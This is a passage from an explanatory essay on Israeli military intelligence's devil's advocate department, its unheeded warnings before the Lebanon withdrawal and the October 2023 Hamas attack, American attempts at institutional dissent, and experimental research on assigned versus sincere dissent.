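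- On 27 September he repeated the argument at a weekly discussion before the head of Aman.

He said Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it saw the strategic situation changing. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. Presumably Hamas stood to lose from both. He said the notes went to "all decision-makers in the military and the political echelon".

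The public knows about the warnings from a letter he wrote on 3 December, eight weeks after the attack. Channel 12 obtained the letter, and The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* quotes from the channel's report. He can hardly have invented the notes, because he gave dates and named readers who could check them. His summary of them is less certain, because anyone describing his own warning after a catastrophe will tend to stress the parts that came true, and the notes themselves are not public.

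Even in the letter, the officer claims to have predicted only a "confrontation". Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, cite the original Israeli report. Its headline quotes him as saying that he had imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", which is much less than an invasion by thousands of fighters. Later accounts make the warning sound stronger. Hanauer and Connell write that he identified the likelihood of "a Hamas attack from Gaza", and The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* says he predicted that Hamas would soon attack Israel. Both are fair paraphrases, but a reader who knows what happened will take "attack" to mean the attack of 7 October.

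Someone who believed the notes in September 2023 would probably have prepared for the wrong kind of attack. Hamas had fired 4,300 rockets in 11 days in 2021. According to Hanauer and Connell, Israel then shifted its intelligence effort to rockets and stopped assessing whether Hamas might invade. Only three people in the army's Gaza Division still followed Hamas's ground forces, and Israel assumed that any incursion would involve a few dozen fighters. A higher alert against kidnappings might still have saved lives. The commander of one of the first battalions to respond said that an hour's warning would have been enough to close the roads and put the local security squads on alert.

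Another part of Aman had the information missing from the warning. Sergeant V. of Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had studied "Jericho Wall", a Hamas plan for a large cross-border attack that Israel had obtained. In late September or early October she wrote to senior intelligence officers that Hamas had trained forces for the plan and could carry it out on command. A lieutenant colonel had already told her that her warnings sounded "imaginary". V. knew what Hamas could do, and the head of the department had a reason why it might act soon, but the quoted parts of his letter do not mention Jericho Wall. Citing the army's own investigations, Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that the chief of staff did not know about the plan.

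These accounts also don't mention any earlier attempt by the department to dispute Aman's view of Hamas, and the letter refers only to "the weeks before the war". But Aman had misread Hamas for years, according to Amit Saar, who headed its Research Division on 7 October. On Lebanon, Even set out his case more than two years before the withdrawal, which left time for discussions, a second document and a change of prime minister. In 2023 the department's first known note came 16 days before the attack.

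### A smaller department in a less critical service

In a chapter of Maarachot's book on intelligence and 7 October, Assaf Heller, a reserve colonel who served in Aman, attributes the late start to changes in the department over the past decade. He writes that it shrank, published less and kept to subjects on which it was less likely to quarrel with the Research Division. Hanauer and Connell, citing the Israeli press, put its staff at one civilian employee of the army and a few reservists. If that is right, the department had nobody who could spend months studying Hamas while someone else covered Iran and Lebanon.

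Heller also says that he heard the head of Aman and the head of the Research Division rebuke the head of the department for gently questioning assessments and decisions that Aman had already settled. This account rests on his recollection alone, and he does not say when it happened or name the officers. He says the "personal opinion" paper, which any analyst may write, had also almost fallen out of use. He argues that nobody needed to forbid dissent, because junior officers could work out what their superiors wanted.

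Heller traces this to a change in Aman's work. Aman had become very good at finding secrets, such as where an enemy keeps a missile or when a weapons convoy will leave, and the army's campaign of air strikes rewarded that skill. It spent less time on what he calls mysteries, such as what an enemy will decide to do, which no intercepted message can reveal. An officer who is used to secrets will ask for a report that proves the department's claim, and the department usually has none. Kashi met the same objection over Lebanon, so the problem is older than the decade Heller describes, but it had probably become worse.

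Other writers disagree about how much dissent there was. Uri Bar-Joseph, a historian of the 1973 failure, concludes in the same Maarachot book that the mechanisms of control and doubt failed in 2023 as they had in 1973. In Milshtein (2026), *50 years and one day*, he adds that many people in Aman warned of war in 1973, whereas most of the directorate was wrong in 2023. Hanauer and Connell stress the many border sentries and junior analysts who did raise the alarm. Both accounts could be true if the alarm came mostly from people who watched the fence and listened to the radios, while those who wrote the assessments agreed with one another. In that case, the department was nearly alone in dissenting among those whose job was to assess Hamas's intentions.

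Hanauer and Connell doubt that any amount of staff or resources would have persuaded commanders who were so sure of their view. They found no request from anyone senior for a sceptical reading of the Gaza intelligence before the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, asked for one in the early hours of 7 October. The head of Aman had heard such a reading at his weekly meeting ten days earlier.

### What Aman has changed

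Israel National News describes a large reform of Aman since the attack, most of it in field intelligence. The army has doubled the number of intelligence officers in each battalion, placed intelligence centres with the fighting units and shortened the time between finding a target and firing at it. This continues the trend that Heller blames. Officials also speak of humility, constant scepticism and listening to junior soldiers, but the report names no office or procedure meant to encourage these and does not mention the department.

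Dozens of Aman reservists, some of them lieutenant colonels, complained of the same gap in a letter to the State Comptroller. According to Ynetnews' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset*, they wrote that Aman had not created a structured system to ensure that dissenters are heard, and they asked for a critical oversight body within the army. Aman has had a similar body, the devil's advocate department, since 1974. The reservists may not have thought it counted, or it may have become too small for them to notice.

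In 2007, Kuperwasser described a service in which dissenters had nothing to fear. In his chapter on the failure, *הסערה המושלמת* ("The Perfect Storm"), he now calls for Aman to rethink its training and control processes.

### The inquiries

The army has so far investigated itself. Halevi ordered the inquiries in March 2024, and the army released the main ones in February 2025. *The verdict is clear* (Shoval, 2025) counts 77 of them and criticises them for reading like a defence statement, with the chief of staff in effect investigating his own conduct. Halevi's successor as chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, appointed a committee of experts under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, to check their quality. The committee began work on 22 March 2025, according to Israel National News. *New IDF probe reveals failures in five Oct. 7 investigations* (Bob) reports that five of the investigations had to be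 redone. Zamir then called for a wider inquiry that would include the government.

The cabinet appointed the Agranat Commission within weeks of the 1973 war, but three years after the Hamas attack Israel still has no equivalent. Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister at the time, wanted the coalition and the opposition to choose the members between them, and *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026) describes a long deadlock over who should appoint them. After the 2026 election, Gadi Eisenkot, the officer who had passed the department's Lebanon papers to Barak, was asked to form a government. On 25 November the new parliament voted 65 to 50 to give initial approval to a bill for a state commission. According to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry*, the commission would have five members and a year to produce an interim report,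 but the bill still has to pass three more readings.

Such a commission could establish who opened the September notes and what they did next. Public evidence is limited so far. *'This was communicated at every level'* (Karni and Liebermann, 2026) reports that a former senior aide said people inside the system had warned Netanyahu of a possible war. It is not known whether the department's notes were among those warnings.

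### The warnings that nobody quotes

Both cases became famous because the department was right. If Hamas had not attacked in the autumn of 2023, no television channel would have reported the officer's letter. The Maarachot history describes some of the department's errors, such as its misjudgement of the Syrian reactor, but nobody has published a list of the department's warnings and their outcomes.

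Suppose the department had written three ipcha documents a year for 50 years, or 150 in all, with no insight. If Aman's assessments were wrong one time in 20, the opposite view would still have been right seven or eight times. In this invented example, chance alone would produce enough striking successes to make the department look perceptive. The department also writes dozens of other papers a year, which gives it many more chances to be right.

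The same gap makes the September warnings hard to judge, because the letter does not show how often the department had given such warnings before. A busy minister could reasonably have ignored the 2023 notes if the department had said every autumn that Hamas was about to act, but they deserved urgent attention if it had never said so before.

The former heads reject this way of judging the department. They say that if it could be more accurate than the researchers, Aman should replace the researchers with it. They see its task as pointing out the exception, and think a few successes would justify its negligible cost. This is a reasonable defence of false alarms, since a surprise war does far more harm than an unnecessary meeting. But readers also lose patience with false alarms, and without knowing how many there were, nobody can tell whether Aman's leaders were stubborn or just tired of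 them.

They would rather judge the department by its influence on how senior officers and researchers think. By that test it did badly in both cases, and they concede that over Lebanon it was much better at analysis than at persuasion. The choice of cases distorts the picture here too, this time against the department. If it had talked Aman out of a mistake, there would have been no surprise, and probably no one would have written about it. Two disputes that Aman won can't show how often it gives way, but they do show that an office can put a largely correct objection to the right people, in writing and more than once, without changing the assessment.

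## Copies abroad and experiments on assigned dissent

Aman's leaders heard the department's objections over Lebanon and Hamas but kept their own view. Many people outside Israel imagine a much stronger system that comes from a film, where a rule forces the country to take unlikely dangers seriously.

### The tenth man

In the film *World War Z* (2013), Israel is better prepared than any other country for a zombie outbreak because of a rule that when nine advisers dismiss a danger, a tenth must oppose them. In the Maarachot history's retelling, the tenth adviser must also examine the danger in depth, however absurd it seems. Sternberg and his co-authors treat the rule as fiction and cite no Israeli order or procedure as its basis.

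The rule would not have helped much in Israel's actual failures. It applies only when everybody agrees, but Lieutenant Siman-Tov objected before the 1973 war, and Sergeant V. and the head of the department objected before October 2023. They needed someone to act on their objections, as Israel does in the film when it prepares for whatever the tenth man finds.

The history compares the scene with the investor John Templeton's saying that you should build a bridge the way ten engineers agree to build it, but shouldn't buy a share that ten analysts agree is cheap. The advice makes sense for shares, because people who think a share is cheap buy it and push up the price. It applies only partly to intelligence. Aman's belief that Egypt wouldn't attack did not itself make an attack more likely, though an enemy who knows about such a belief can exploit it. Agreement among analysts is a good reason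 to check their work, but it is not evidence that they are wrong.

### More recommendations than copies

In October 2007 Kuperwasser presented Israel's reforms as lessons for American readers, who were still debating the intelligence failures over the 11 September 2001 attacks and Iraq's nonexistent weapons. He wrote that Israel had suffered no comparable failure in recent years. Even if that was true, it did not show that the department had prevented one. His argument can no longer be made, because Israeli intelligence failed to foresee the Hamas attack of October 2023.

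Others have recommended the idea for different kinds of work. In a May 2020 article in *Foreign Policy*, Elisabeth Braw proposed a devil's advocate as protection against the next pandemic. Avner Barnea, the former Shin Bet official, has recommended the method to companies that study their competitors. In September 2020, an article in the Israeli business newspaper *TheMarker* called for an Ipcha Mistabra unit in the Finance Ministry, like the one Military Intelligence set up after the Yom Kippur War.

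Copies are harder to find, and Sternberg and his co-authors could name few companies with a permanent department for critical thinking. Their example from public health was temporary. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set competing research teams to work on the disease.

### The American attempt

The United States considered a similar office at the same time as Israel and because of the same war. American analysts had also missed the attack, and two days before it the intelligence agencies judged major hostilities unlikely in a joint report. William Colby had become director of central intelligence a month earlier, which put him in charge of the CIA and nominally of the other agencies. He wrote to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that analysis needed "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus". His staff said that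 everyone wanted such a mechanism but would argue over the details.

In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for the intelligence community, had a member of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts as an experiment. By November his staff had used an advocate three times, once on a paper about Soviet détente policy. That month the Product Review Division, which assessed the agencies' finished work, produced a proposal. The division had mainly interviewed past and present managers of analysis, so the people whose work an advocate would criticise had a large say in judging whether the idea was practical.

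Most of them opposed a permanent institution. They thought analysts could settle disagreements better while drafting, and noted that many papers had very tight deadlines. Some added that an advocate who is known to be playing a role drifts towards extreme positions. One national intelligence officer, a senior official who coordinated the agencies' assessments, asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary position that the agencies had no grounds for accepting. This is a serious objection to ipcha documents as well. Aman's 2008 procedure partly addresses it by requiring the Research Division to reply in writing, so that someone has to weigh the two arguments.

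The proposal's options ranged from an occasional challenger to a new office as large as the whole staff of national intelligence officers. According to the proposal, managers were generally most willing to accept the options least likely to have a real effect.

Richard Shryock, who headed the division, wanted the advocate to be someone who did not share the analysts' preconceptions and did not read all the current intelligence. Aman did nearly the opposite, choosing experienced officers with broad access to intelligence. Such insiders are less likely than outsiders to miss a fact but more likely to share a mistaken assumption. George Carver, who supervised the national intelligence officers, objected to the whole idea in a memo entitled "Devilish Advocacy", writing that although majorities are sometimes wrong, it is rash to assume that they always are.

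In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a compromise under which Carver's office would appoint a senior officer as devil's advocate for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious harm if wrong. This would have let the supervisor of the assessments decide which of them to challenge. No known record shows that Colby made a decision, and the proposal seems to have lapsed without anyone rejecting it.

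Israel probably went further because it had suffered heavy losses in the war and the head of Aman had lost his post, whereas the Americans had misjudged someone else's war. It was also probably easier for Aman, which could set up a small section on its own staff, while Colby needed several agencies to cooperate. Those agencies could already dissent from one another's assessments, so the United States had less need to assign someone to dissent than Israel, where Aman had been the only body producing such assessments.

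A better-known American exercise, Team A/Team B, followed in 1976, but it did not grow out of Colby's proposal. Critics of détente wanted outsiders to reassess Soviet strategic forces. Two of the outside teams worked quietly with the government's analysts on air defence and missile accuracy. A third, under the historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and wrote a long attack on the analysts that was promptly leaked. Many intelligence professionals remember the episode as politicised intelligence. Its dissenters were sincere, but people who select dissenters for views they already hold can decide which way the dissent will go.

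In 1982 a panel of senior reviewers was still proposing to try devil's advocacy on one or two subjects. A lasting unit came only after the attacks of September 2001. Two days after them, the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, ordered the CIA to set up a Red Cell, a small group that writes papers to provoke thought rather than to give an authoritative assessment. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, created a devil's advocate post. American officials knew about the Israeli department, since the CIA's journal had reprinted an Israeli officer's article about it in 1985. But the Red Cell is not simply a copy, because it also resembles the small outside panel among the options of 1974.

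### The Mossad and Shin Bet

The idea did not spread easily within Israel either. In a review for INSS, Kobi Michael describes the attempts in the Mossad and Shin Bet, and a joint body for all the services, as failures. The unfavourable verdict is more believable because Doron Matza, who co-wrote the history, had headed Shin Bet's version and was partly judging his own work.

Michael does not explain the failures in detail. These services were Israeli, like Aman, and knew its experience of 1973 at first hand, but that was not enough to make an internal critic succeed. The history's motto is that without an institution of control there is no culture of control. The American study of 1974 ended with nearly the opposite view, quoting a supporter of devil's advocacy who thought the institution mattered less than the general attitude of the people producing intelligence. The Israeli failures suggest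 that an institution needs some support from the culture around it, but they don't show that the culture would have managed without the institution.

### What happens when someone is assigned to disagree

Psychologists and management researchers have used experiments to try to measure the effect of a devil's advocate. Organisations' histories cannot isolate this effect because organisations differ in so many other ways.

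A 1990 meta-analysis by the management researcher Charles Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Their summary does not give the size of the difference. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report past research in which groups performed better with either a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry than with unchallenged expert advice. In dialectical inquiry, the critic proposes an alternative plan as well as attacking the first one.

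The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives her own account of two experiments. In the first, groups of four sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to choose compensation from eight bands, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". All the participants favoured less than $150,000. Each saw messages that seemed to come from the other three but that the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third, person B, either agreed too, sincerely argued for high compensation, or made the same arguments after the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

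Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position than the first group did.

Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate hardens the majority's view. But the comparison she reports is with sincere dissent, so it does not show that people became more stubborn than they would have been with no dissent at all. Damages for pain and suffering have no correct amount, so the experiment measured how balanced people's thinking was, not whether their answers were right.

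The second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether it helps if the group knows what the advocate really believes. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. One member worked for the experimenters and typed the same prepared comments in all four versions of the experiment. Afterwards the participants listed as many solutions as they could.

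| Dissenter | What the group knew about her own view | Effect on solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere, not assigned | She believed her argument | More solutions, and more creative ones |
| Assigned advocate | Nothing | No significant difference |
| Assigned advocate | She believed the opposite | No significant difference |
| Assigned advocate | She believed her argument | No significant difference |

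The result in the last row is the most surprising, and it is directly relevant to the department. Shmuel Even believed what he wrote about Lebanon, but he wrote it as an ipcha document and as head of an office whose job was to object. If the experiment is a guide, his sincerity would not have made up for his assigned role. However, the experiment may have found "no significant difference" because it was too small to detect a modest effect, and Nemeth's account does not include the number of participants.

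Two other experiments used groups whose members really disagreed. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers tested whether the groups mainly sought information that supported their preferred choice. Real disagreement prevented this better than the advocate did, apparently in large part because it affected the groups' confidence. The 201 participants made only 67 groups, or about 17 for each of the four combinations if the researchers divided them evenly.

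Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) used the same kind of design in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* to study why groups keep putting money into a losing course of action. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate did this less. An advocate may therefore do more good by bringing existing doubts into the discussion than by inventing new ones. For Aman, this would mean that the department is least useful when analysts are unanimous, which is when the tenth man is supposed to step in.

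### Why people discount the role, and why an office may still help

Nemeth's explanation is that people don't engage with an advocate as they would with a real opponent, because nobody can change the mind of someone who is acting. She makes the same point in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. Aman's officers seem to have reacted this way when they asked the presenters of the Egypt paper what they really thought, and asked Captain Levy the same about Lebanon.

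*Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, adds that an assigned advocate gains little by pressing the case hard, and so often doesn't. This seems less true of a permanent office, whose head has a professional reputation at stake. Kashi, for example, went back to his file on Hezbollah's missiles every month for three years. But a permanent critic also has to keep working with the people he annoys.

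The extract recommends encouraging real dissent instead, and the experiments support that advice if real dissenters will speak. In the laboratory they always spoke, because the experimenters had scripted the dissent. In an army, a lieutenant who disagrees may keep quiet, or his superior may withhold his paper. Sternberg and his co-authors argue that people naturally defend their own work, and that criticism must not depend on a few exceptional officers. Schwenk's comparison is more relevant than Nemeth's where the alternative to an assigned critic is silence.

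The role can also protect sincere dissent, as it did for the major who presented his suspicion of a Syrian reactor as a kind of ipcha. But the label presumably makes an argument easier to ignore.

The Catholic Church offers a rough comparison from outside the laboratory. It created its devil's advocate in 1587 and abolished the traditional post in 1983. The Maarachot history links the abolition to a surge in new saints, but the Church simplified the whole procedure in the same reform, so the advocate's absence may explain only part of the increase. When the Church later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had called her a fraud, to argue against her, then decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that Hitchens improved the scrutiny of the evidence, but evidently a sincere critic, like an assigned one, can fail to change the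 decision.

### How far the laboratory resembles Aman

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, came closer to working life than some other experiments by studying rising middle managers over a period of time rather than in a single session. But managers in a laboratory do not risk their careers by disagreeing, and no enemy is trying to deceive them. Aman's researchers have dealt with the same critics for years and may have learned to take them seriously or to ignore them, which a short experiment cannot reproduce.

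The department also writes for people outside the group it criticises, whereas the dissenters in Nemeth's experiments addressed only the majority. For example, Barak's office welcomed the department's papers on Lebanon, while Aman's leaders rejected them.

She gave sincere and assigned dissenters identical arguments to measure the effect of the role alone, so her design leaves out another possible benefit of a devil's advocate, which is finding new arguments and facts. A department with access to secret reports can find ones that nobody else has put forward, as Kashi did when he reread the intelligence on coastal missiles. His reports would have been just as informative whether or not his readers thought he was playing a part. The experiments therefore count much more against the ipcha document, whose author openly argues an assigned case, than against the department's work of checking the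 evidence.
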